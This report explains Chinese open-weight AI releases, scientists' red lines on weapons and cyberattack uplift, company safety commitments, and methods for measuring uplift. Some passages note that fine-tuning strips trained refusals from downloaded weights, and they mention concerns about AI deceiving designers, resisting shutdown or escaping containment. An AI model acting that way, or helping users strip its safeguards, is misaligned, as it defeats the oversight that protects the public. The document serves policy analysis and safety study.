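# Chinese Open-Weight AI Models and the Red Lines on Weapons Uplift

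## What are the Chinese open-weight models, and what does weapons uplift mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Since early 2025, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Alibaba have published the weights of some of the most capable models in the world. Leading Chinese scientists and institutions have also endorsed red lines, which are levels of capability or harm that AI must never reach. The red lines cover substantial help with building biological or chemical weapons, and serious cyberattacks that an AI system carries out by itself. Whether the releases are compatible with the red lines depends on how much the models can help someone who means harm, and on what a developer can still do to prevent that after release.

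In July 2026 outside testers had eleven days to examine one of these models before its release became permanent. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, opened its new model Kimi K3 to users of its website and apps on 16 July. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. On 23 July the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, published a joint test of the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 well below the best American models and above the previous best open-weight model. Moonshot published the weights as planned on 27 July, a download of 1.56 terabytes, as the software developer Willison noted that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

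### What publishing the weights means

A language model consists mainly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and they store most of what the model has learned. Training takes enormous computing power, but the finished weights are files that are easy to copy.

Someone who has the files can run the model on their own machines without contacting the developer. They can also train it further on data they choose (fine-tuning) and share the altered version. Most fine-tuning is routine. AI Singapore built a model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, and the screen maker BOE built one for its factories on Chinese open models, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). But fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals. Well-meaning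 users sometimes weaken them by accident, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025).

Not everyone can run K3 on their own hardware. Moonshot recommends using 64 or more AI chips linked together, which is data-centre equipment that a government or a mid-sized company can manage but a person at home can't. Someone at home can still download a smaller model or rent access to K3, which seven providers were already offering through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out.

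Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. The developer can read requests, block some of them with filters outside the model, and cut off a customer. American companies keep such filters on for the public, and UK AISI and CAISI had to have them disabled to measure the models' full capabilities. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can leave out the filters. Refusals trained into the weights can be bypassed too. CAISI wrote in its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust these look in testing.

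By this definition K3 was a closed model for eleven days, and Moonshot had the usual control over it during that time. Three days after launch, the company stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. K3 became an open model on 27 July, and after that nobody needed a subscription to use it.

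A developer also cannot take a release back. There is "no undo button," as Özcan and colleagues put it, because people can copy and redistribute the files indefinitely. For example, when DeepSeek launched DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026, it announced that it was phasing out V4-Pro and would send all requests for it to the new model. This worked for DeepSeek's own customers but did not affect the copies of V4-Pro that other people had downloaded since April.

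Licences don't solve the problem. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used them for Chinese military purposes. Moonshot's terms have grown stricter, but the clauses that Willison quotes protect its revenue. Large companies that built on Kimi K2 had to display its name, and hosting businesses with more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months need a separate agreement to use K3 commercially.

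Chinese companies and newspapers often call these models "open source". Strictly, an open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its training for outsiders to study how it was made. Few developers anywhere publish that much. The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights are what a person needs to run and alter the model.

### The main releases

DeepSeek's R1 made the practice famous. The Hangzhou start-up published the model on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allows free copying and reuse. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives R1's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at each step. This design, known as a mixture of experts, divides the model into many sub-networks and uses a few at a time, which saves computing power. Most large Chinese models released since then use the same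 design.

The models have also grown. The South China Morning Post reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 has one trillion parameters and came out in two versions, a base model for users to train further and another ready for conversation. Mehta (2026), in *China's Moonshot releases a new open-source model Kimi K2.5*, reported on 27 January that its successor handles images and video as well as text. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in April, and K3 reached 2.8 trillion in July. Alibaba has instead released models in a wide range of sizes. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark, used versions of Qwen3.5 with 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the smallest of these need far less hardware than K3.

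In July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). But in November, Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights. The smaller Qwen3.8 Flash is open, and *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) lists it among the open-weight models tested. DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (Franzen, 2026) confirmed that V4.1-Flash has the permissive MIT licence, and Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 November. People's Daily calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world, which implies that it is at least as large as K3.

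The table gives total parameters. The GLM-5.2 figure is the least certain because it comes from a comparison in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a competing family of open models.

| Model | Developer | Date | Size | Full weights public? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion | Yes | *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* |
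| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | Yes | South China Morning Post; Willison |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 27 January 2026 | Unconfirmed | Yes | Mehta |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 2026 | Up to 397 billion | Yes | *J-tau* |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April 2026 (preview) | 1.6 trillion | Yes | DeepSeek |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | By June 2026 | Probably 753 billion | Yes | UK AISI and CAISI; *K2-Horizon* |
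| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July 2026; weights 27 July | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Moonshot AI; Willison |
| Qwen3.8 flagship | Alibaba | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | Promised in July; release unconfirmed | Xinhua |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Weights August 2026 | Unconfirmed | Yes | Ding and Anderson |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 10 September 2026 | 552 billion | Yes | DeepSeek; Franzen |
| Latest Qwen flagship | Alibaba | Reported November 2026 | Unconfirmed | No | Ding and Anderson |
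| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Weights by 27 November 2026 | At least 2.8 trillion | Yes | People's Daily |

The gap between these models and the best closed ones varies by subject. On Japanese finance exams, Sugiura and colleagues found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among the open-weight models but 12 percentage points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On one test of agentic coding, though, K3.1 Pro reportedly beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sugiura and colleagues argue that open-weight developers have nearly caught up in the fields they work hardest on, but not in specialised ones. A model's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how much it knows about, say, virology. The exam gap also shrank to about 4 points when the models could use a terminal and search the web, and anyone misusing a model could give it the same tools.

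### Why the companies publish

The American company Meta popularised open-weight models with Llama in 2023, and OpenAI and Google publish them too. But OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have been releasing the weights of their flagships, for good commercial reasons.

Computing power is probably the least obvious of them. American export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to advanced chips since 2022, and the shortage has affected their services. Moonshot had to turn away subscribers in July, and DeepSeek's service went down for about five hours in October, which some experts blamed on a lack of computing resources, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out 'faster, leaner' updated AI model*. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model can release the weights so that other firms can run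 it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that open weights "unlock all that extra compute capacity" that other firms have already built. Chan thinks the chip controls make the strategy more attractive but don't fully explain it.

Chinese models are also gaining users. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) attributed 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to Chinese developers in the year to August 2025, and 15.8% to American developers. By July 2026 Xinhua, citing Hugging Face data, put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. Xinhua is a state news agency with an interest in promoting Chinese AI, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that nobody has a full picture of where open models end up, but there is little doubt that the Chinese share is growing. Users bring revenue even when the weights are free, because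 many prefer to pay for a hosted version, an agent platform or help with fine-tuning. Moonshot charges for K3 on its own service, and most of the outside hosts that Willison saw on the first day charged the same price.

Meinhardt and colleagues write that researchers at these laboratories also see open release as a way to earn credibility abroad, and that once some companies had published good models under permissive licences, the others came under pressure to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models until the company released its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025. Official encouragement has helped. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference to encourage open source, though The Wire China (2026) notes that his speech also contained a warning about AI.

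All of these benefits go to the company that publishes the model. If a stranger misuses it, the harm falls mostly on other people, so the company can't judge when to stop from its commercial interest alone.

### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using a model. The increase has to be measured against a baseline, and much of the argument about open models is about which baseline to use.

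Marginal uplift is how much a new tool improves on what people could already do with the tools available. In an example with invented numbers, 100 people who have never repaired bicycle brakes try to do so. With only a toolbox, 10 succeed. With a search engine and repair videos as well, 60 succeed, and adding a new AI model raises that to 65. Together, these aids produce 55 more successes than the toolbox alone, but the model's marginal uplift is only 5, because 50 of those people would have succeeded without it. The tools already available include earlier models. If 63 people would succeed using last year's model, which is free to download, the new model's marginal uplift is 2.

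Marginal uplift is the fairer measure of what a single release adds, but it misses the cumulative effect of many releases. This matters particularly for open weights because nobody can withdraw the older models, so every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten models in a row each add 2 successes, they add 20 in total, yet each developer can truthfully report that its own model made almost no difference.

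The effect of uplift also depends on whom the model helps. Walking a beginner through the brake repair lets one more person do what any mechanic can already do, while helping an engineer design a new kind of brake could produce something nobody has managed to build. With weapons, helping novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack but leaves the worst possible attack about as bad as before. Helping experts can make the worst attack worse, though only a few people could use that help. Novice uplift is also easier to test, because specialists already know the right answers and can grade the attempts, whereas a new discovery has no known answer to grade against.

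Many people fall between the two. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues described a broad consensus that future models would very likely give significant help to motivated users of average expertise in a field. Open weights especially suit an organised group of such people, because it can afford the hardware, retrain the model in private and leave no record with any provider.

The definition of uplift fits cyberattacks less well. When a model breaks into a network by itself, the skill of the person who started it hardly matters, so testers measure how far the model gets alone. UK AISI gives models narrow tasks that test single skills and also runs them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry an attack through many steps.

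UK AISI and CAISI are the main government testers of the Chinese models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking in November of that year, and GLM-5.2 in 2026. UK AISI has tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for hacking ability. Companies, non-profit groups and Chinese laboratories also run tests. All of these parties have a stake in the results. CAISI belongs to the department that administers the chip export controls, and its 2025 announcement on DeepSeek covered cost and market adoption as well as security. The developers publish the scores that sell their models, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that, according to CAISI, many leading models performed differently in independent tests than in their developers' reports.

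## What red lines have Chinese scientists and institutions endorsed?

Leading Chinese scientists have signed a statement that AI must never give people substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. Most of the companies that publish China's strongest open-weight models have signed nothing comparable. Z.ai comes closest, because its chief executive signed that statement and its chief scientist signed the follow-up. DeepSeek and Alibaba have made only a general safety pledge that leaves out weapons, and Moonshot was not among the first companies to sign even that. None of these texts is legally binding on developers.

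### The Beijing statement of March 2024

The most specific wording comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists draft joint statements. Turing Award winners Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. The second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

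The statement has five red lines. Three concern loss of human control: AI systems copying or improving themselves without approval, seeking power, or deceiving their designers and regulators. The other two concern weapons and cyberattacks.

Under the weapons clause, no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". The statement defines none of these words, and the clause's scope depends on three of them.

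The clause sets no amount or baseline for "substantially." A developer comparing a model with earlier free models and a tester comparing it with a search engine could reach opposite conclusions, and both could claim to have applied the clause correctly.

"Actors" could mean a government laboratory, a terrorist group or one student, so the result of a test depends on whether the testers recruit novices or experts.

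"Design" is the narrowest of the three. Someone who reproduces a known weapon doesn't design anything, and most of the difficulty is in obtaining materials and making the weapon work. On a strict reading, a model could guide a beginner through all of that without crossing the line. The signatories can hardly have meant this. In its account of the meeting, IDAIS describes the line as covering systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction". Noema, which published the next IDAIS statement, used the same phrase to explain the Beijing lines in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Both summaries also drop "substantially", which makes the popular version of the red line considerably stricter than the signed one.

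Under the second half of the clause, AI systems should not "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". Only states can join a treaty, so the literal wording is odd. A more sensible reading is that AI should not substantially help people do what the conventions prohibit. The conventions ban developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons as well as designing them, so this reading covers most of what the first half leaves out for biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't extend to nuclear or radiological weapons, which neither convention covers.

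The cyber clause prohibits AI systems that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Applying it doesn't require a baseline, because it concerns what the system can do alone. But the signatories didn't say how much human involvement "autonomously" allows. An attack presumably still counts if a person picks the target and leaves the rest to the model, since otherwise the clause would cover almost nothing. It is less clear whether an attack counts if a person steps in twice to correct the model's mistakes. The signatories also gave no figure for "serious" losses, and a loss that ruins a small company may be trivial to a bank.

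The two clauses treat safeguards differently. The weapons clause depends on how much a model actually increases people's abilities, so a model that knows a lot about pathogens but reliably refuses to share that knowledge would comply. The cyber clause depends on what a system can do, so a model capable of a damaging attack arguably crosses the line even if it normally refuses. Publishing the weights removes much of this difference, because users can train the refusals away.

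The scientists said developers should "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed", and suggested doing so through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. By that standard, finding no evidence of harm is not enough. They also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, partly to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Open release is a form of distribution, although the statement never mentions open weights.

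Thirteen signatories came from China. Besides Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, they included Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, former diplomat Fu Ying and three leaders of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Two came from companies that build large models: Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba signed.

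The signatories are individuals and the statement has no legal force, but they do have influence. IDAIS reports that they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it doesn't name the officials or mention any promise. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American non-profit, reports that Yao, Xue and Zeng have since become leaders of CnAISDA, the body founded in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, traces CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s.

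### Venice: whom developers have to convince

In Beijing, the scientists hadn't specified who should judge a developer's evidence. Six months later, at a meeting in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, they wrote in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that developers of the most advanced systems "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that what they develop or deploy will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. The scientists did not name the authority in any country.

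They also proposed early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line or over it. A threshold might be a score on an exam for specialists, set low enough that a model reaches it well before it could help anyone build a weapon. Limited testing is enough for a model below the threshold, but once a model crosses it, the developer has to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later adopted a similar scheme in its own framework, with a yellow line below the red line.

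This is workable because a regulator can use a test that warns early enough without finding the exact point at which help becomes "substantial". The signatories left the choice of tests and scores to later work.

The Venice statement doesn't mention open weights, and parts of it are hard to apply to them. The scientists thought testing before deployment wasn't enough and wanted monitoring afterwards. One of their examples was an automatic check that shuts a model down when someone runs it outside the setting for which its developer judged it safe. A developer can't shut down downloaded copies this way, so for an open-weight model nearly all the reassurance has to come from the safety case before release.

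Many of the Beijing signatories signed again, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu and Zeng. Two researchers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory joined them, as did Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were again absent. Like its predecessor, the statement is a recommendation.

A fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people and escape control, not with weapons. Its signatories called for red lines that outsiders can verify. They included Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese model developer StepFun, according to a copy of the IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

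### London: the text that mentions open weights

The fifth meeting returned to misuse. It took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, and its statement is known as the London Declaration. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories. Zhang's institute published the whole text, with an official Chinese translation, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). (The Chinese title is about preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society.)

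The signatories addressed states, particularly the United States and China. They predicted that within a year, groups and individuals with very little capacity of their own would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delay before release, but the declaration contains no new red lines. They wanted these levels in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". A delay gives defenders time to repair the flaws a model can find, and the signatories considered this especially important for open-weight releases, "which are irreversible".

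Three months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after an eleven-day wait. The wait left time for outside tests, which were one element of this plan, but no legal agreement required Moonshot to act on the results.

On biology, the signatories wrote that safeguards built into models are "fragile and routinely bypassed", especially in open-weight models. Their main recommendation for these models was to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They called this one of the few measures available and expected it to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but did not consider it a lasting solution. They also wanted governments to keep the most worrying pathogen data away from people who might use it for malicious fine-tuning.

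These recommendations only make sense if developers go on publishing weights, so the signatories weren't asking for a general ban. Two of their other recommendations are stricter. They said developers should put access controls, such as identity checks, on models with the most advanced hacking abilities. They also said that until society has better defences, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have access to high-consequence biological capabilities. A developer can't check the identity of everyone who copies a file, so these two recommendations seem to rule out open release for a model that reaches either level, although the signatories did not say so or define the levels.

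The London text also clarifies parts of the Beijing clause. The signatories wanted governments to test for "meaningful uplift" for both experts and non-experts, so both groups count as actors. They also cited controlled studies in which AI gave people substantial help with planning virology work, compared with having only the internet. That comparison provides a baseline, although "meaningful" is no more precise than the Beijing clause's "substantially".

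Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang signed both the 2024 Beijing text and the 2026 declaration. In 2024 they wanted to rule out a substantial increase in the ability to design weapons, and in 2026 they reported a substantial increase in a related skill, planning laboratory procedures. That skill is not the same as designing a weapon, and the signatories didn't claim that any system had crossed the Beijing red line. The studies they cited concern the most advanced AI systems in general, and the declaration names no Chinese model. Still, AI systems must be closer to the red line than they appeared to be in 2024.

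The English and Chinese versions define non-state actors differently. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote covers anyone who acts without authorisation from a government, whether for ideology, money or something else. Neither definition includes governments, but a private hacking company working for one could fall under the English definition and not the Chinese one.

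### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it. The people include Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng, and the organisations include BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Z.ai.

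Z.ai's signature matters because the company itself signed, whereas only individual employees had signed the IDAIS statements. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list of organisations. Nor are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, although some of their employees signed as individuals.

The call Z.ai signed, however, commits it to fairly little. It mentions engineered pandemics as a danger but doesn't draw a line on weapons, and the organisers say the campaign endorses no specific red lines. Their website gives examples. One would prohibit deploying AI systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction", which is broader than the Beijing clause because it omits "substantially" and covers all of development. Another would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. That phrase could easily apply to publishing the weights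 of a strong hacking model. But the organisers warn that these examples may not reflect every signatory's views, so nobody can hold Z.ai to them.

### What the Chinese government has endorsed

China's main official text on AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The standards committee TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, refining the classification of AI risks and introducing principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls TC260 the country's most influential AI standards body. The official newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that the government had drafted the framework with research organisations and leading companies (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*).

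Version 2.0 of the framework treats the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk to manage. Sheehan and Singer also found growing concern in it about the abuse of open-source models. The framework has a different kind of authority from the scientists' statements because it comes from inside the state. But it is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. Binding limits are more likely to come from the draft export rules.

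TC260 replaced this version with Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that the new version updates its risk classification and makes recommendations on technical safeguards and governance. The passages MIRI cites concern loss of control, including AI that improves itself, deceives people, resists shutdown or breaks out of containment.

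China's leaders have also spoken about misuse in general terms. According to MIRI, Xi Jinping called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to prevent "abuses and malicious use" at the July 2026 Shanghai conference where he encouraged open source. China had already signed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which governments expressed particular concern about AI risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. A year later, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That agreement applies to the two governments' own arsenals, so a developer can't breach it by publishing a model.

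China's oldest and strictest obligations come from the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention, binding treaties that long predate modern AI. Whether publishing a model could ever count as assistance under them is an open question. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, states that China stands for the complete prohibition and destruction of all weapons of mass destruction and does not help any country to develop them. This promise concerns help to countries, while the main worry about open-weight models is help to private groups and individuals.

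Semi-official contacts have come closer to addressing that worry. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement on biosecurity with NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The two organisations acknowledged that advances in AI and bioscience could let malicious actors cause harm. They described shared priorities but did not set a red line.

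### What the companies have promised

At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading companies from several countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risks that "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The commitments resemble the Venice plan, but the companies choose their own thresholds and judge their own models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Zhipu was the only frontier Chinese company to have signed by January 2025, and called the absence of the others a substantial limitation.

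The commitments are voluntary and don't set a red line on weapons. A company could set its own under them, and that line would be clearer than any in the IDAIS statements if it specified a test and a threshold score.

Many more Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), published that December. The first 17 signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, but not Moonshot. DeepSeek also signed, though an English translation lists it as "DeepQuest", a literal rendering of its Chinese name.

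These companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limitations and carry out safety research. The text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its testing commitment covers large models in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, and its provisions on cyberattacks are meant to protect the companies' own systems. A company could keep all these promises without checking whether its model helps people make weapons.

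The companies promised to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". They did not define "appropriate", and nothing in the text would stop them from publishing a particular model. The alliance describes the commitments as industry self-regulation and lists no penalties.

Z.ai has also gone further than its competitors on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement against developing it without restraint. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight leading AI companies (four American, three Chinese, and Google DeepMind). Zhang was the only one of their chief executives to have signed, and the institute found no signatories from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Z.ai works under the same government as DeepSeek and has signed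 several of these texts without giving up open release, so the difference among Chinese developers can't simply reflect what the authorities permit.

| Who | What they have endorsed | Does it cover weapons or cyberattacks? | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state | Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions; Bletchley Declaration | The conventions ban the weapons without mentioning AI; the declaration expresses concern about misuse | Conventions yes, declaration no |
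| Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin | Beijing, Venice and London statements; Global Call | Yes, both | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Seoul commitments, Chinese industry commitments and Global Call as a company; Beijing statement through its chief executive; Venice statement through its chief scientist | Yes, but only through the two executives | No |
| ByteDance | Chinese industry commitments through Volcano Engine; Beijing statement through its head of research | Yes, but only through one executive | No |
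| DeepSeek | Chinese industry commitments | Nothing on weapons or on a model's ability to attack | No |
| Alibaba | Chinese industry commitments | Nothing on weapons or on a model's ability to attack | No |
| Moonshot AI | Not among the signatories of the Beijing or Venice statements, or the first signatories of the Chinese industry commitments | Nothing | No |

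## How can a test show that a model crosses a weapons red line?

No test can show directly that a model crosses a weapons red line, because nobody can let volunteers build a weapon and count how many succeed. Testers instead measure something safer, such as exam answers, written plans or laboratory work with a harmless virus, and then judge what the result implies about weapons. To test for the substantial increase in ability that the Beijing statement rules out, someone first has to define the threat (who is attempting what, with what resources), choose which ability to measure and what baseline to compare it with, and decide how large an increase counts as substantial.

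### From a red line to a measurement

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, settled all four for a trial of an unreleased model in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). They chose a person with a little scientific training as their threat. For biology, participants needed at least one college course in microbiology or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in the field. Participants planned on behalf of a fictional lone attacker who had $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The baseline was an ordinary internet search.

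Participants wrote attack plans with or without the model, and specialists who didn't know which plans had been written with the model scored them for accuracy, completeness and chance of success. An increase in scores counted as material only if it was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) and was at least 10% of the scoring scale. It also had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan.

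In a test with usable data from 527 participants, the model exceeded the cut-off for radiological weapons only. After Amazon added protections, the model stayed below the cut-off in a second test. There was no material uplift in biology, even though reviewers rated 19% of the instruction they sampled as expert-level or better, so good instruction evidently doesn't guarantee a better plan.

The result can depend on whether the cut-off is an absolute increase or a ratio. Reviewers' lowest average estimate was that the model-assisted biological plans had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Suppose, hypothetically, that plans written without the model had a 1.3% chance. The model would have doubled the chance, but the increase of 1.3 percentage points would be far below the 10-point cut-off. A team that set its cut-off as a ratio could conclude from the same plans that the model had crossed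 the line.

### Knowledge benchmarks

The cheapest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the American non-profit SecureBio, asks how to solve problems that come up in virology laboratories. Its questions are meant to be ones that a web search wouldn't answer. In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no others. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a 2025 review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

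The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is broader and easier than the virology test. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published its 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They removed sensitive material that would be dangerous to publish and asked about related knowledge instead. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, whereas picking combinations of answers at random on the virology test scores at most about 7%. Ho and Berg consider the virology test much more informative because many WMDP questions resemble those in a science quiz.

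A low score on such a benchmark is more conclusive than a high one. Li and colleagues explain that a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help, but one that scores well may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Benchmarks are therefore better suited to an early-warning threshold than to a red line.

But a warning isn't much use if every model sets it off. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from an American start-up, compares 13 open-weight models on another SecureBio test, which covers laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. A score of 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The weakest of the 13 scored 48.3%, so a regulator can't use the comparison with experts to decide which models need a closer look.

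Benchmarks make it easy to compare many models. Ho and Berg count more than 30 models across the published analyses of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The main weakness of benchmarks is that nobody uses the model to do anything. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong.

### Trials with people

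A controlled trial measures how much a model helps the people using it. Testers randomly assign people to two groups, give one group the model, and compare the groups' success rates. Uplift is the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, 2 means it doubled the success rate, and anything below 1 means people did worse with it.

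*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. In the trial, 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. Nobody received a protocol or help from staff. The participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together, these tasks mimic the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

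Four of the 77 people with AI models managed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The uplift ratio is 5.2 divided by 6.6, or 0.79. The AI group therefore did slightly worse, but there were too few successes for the ratio to mean much. Two more in the AI group would have raised it to about 1.18. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

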